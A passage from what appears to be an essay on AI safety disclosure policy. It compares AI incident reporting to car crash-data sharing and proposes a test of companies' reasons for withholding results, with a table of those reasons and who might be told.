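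Such rules may have the same problems as crash-reporting rules in the car industry. Sandhaus and colleagues report that car companies share little crash data beyond the legal minimum, and that the official forms require too little detail to help anyone design a safer car. They propose a tiered system in which companies have to share knowledge that is essential for safety but may keep design insights to themselves. One way to do this would be a shared simulator of dangerous road situations, where every company could test its cars without revealing how its software handles them.

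Something similar could work for AI. A company could share a situation in which its model behaved badly, without revealing how it trained the model, and other developers could test whether their own models do the same. A duty to report failures in this form would be easier to enforce than a duty to publish methods, because an auditor can check a list of incidents against the company's records. Companies would still need another incentive to publish methods, such as the tax breaks the essay suggests or public money for writing them up.

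### Would the company tell a competitor's safety team?

When a company says a result is too dangerous to publish, outsiders can ask whether it would share the result confidentially with a competitor's safety staff. If the danger is misuse by criminals, those staff are among the safest people to tell, and their own models may have the same weakness. A company that still refuses probably has another reason for withholding the result.

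The test has an important exception. If the company fears that a method would speed up the race to build more powerful AI, a competitor is exactly the wrong recipient, since its safety team works down the corridor from its capabilities team. A former OpenAI employee told the essay's author that breakthroughs tend to spread informally. In that case, the company can offer the result to an outside evaluator or a government institute that doesn't build AI systems. The answers an honest company might give depend on its main motive:

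| Main reason for withholding | Competitor's safety team | Evaluator that builds no AI | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by criminals | Yes, in confidence | Yes, in confidence | Not until there is a fix |
| Speeding up the race | Probably not | Yes, in confidence | No |
| Commercial advantage | No | Only under a strict contract | No |
| Bad publicity | Perhaps | Only if it can't publish | No |
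| Lack of time | Yes, as rough notes | Yes, as rough notes | Yes, as rough notes |

As the row on bad publicity shows, a company could pass the test without deserving to. It might tell its competitors about an embarrassing flaw because they may have the same flaw and won't want to talk about it either. The company should therefore also be asked whether it would let the people it told announce that the problem exists. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves announced that the encryption weaknesses existed, and kept only the method secret. A company that wants to hide the problem as well as the method should have to explain whom the announcement would endanger.
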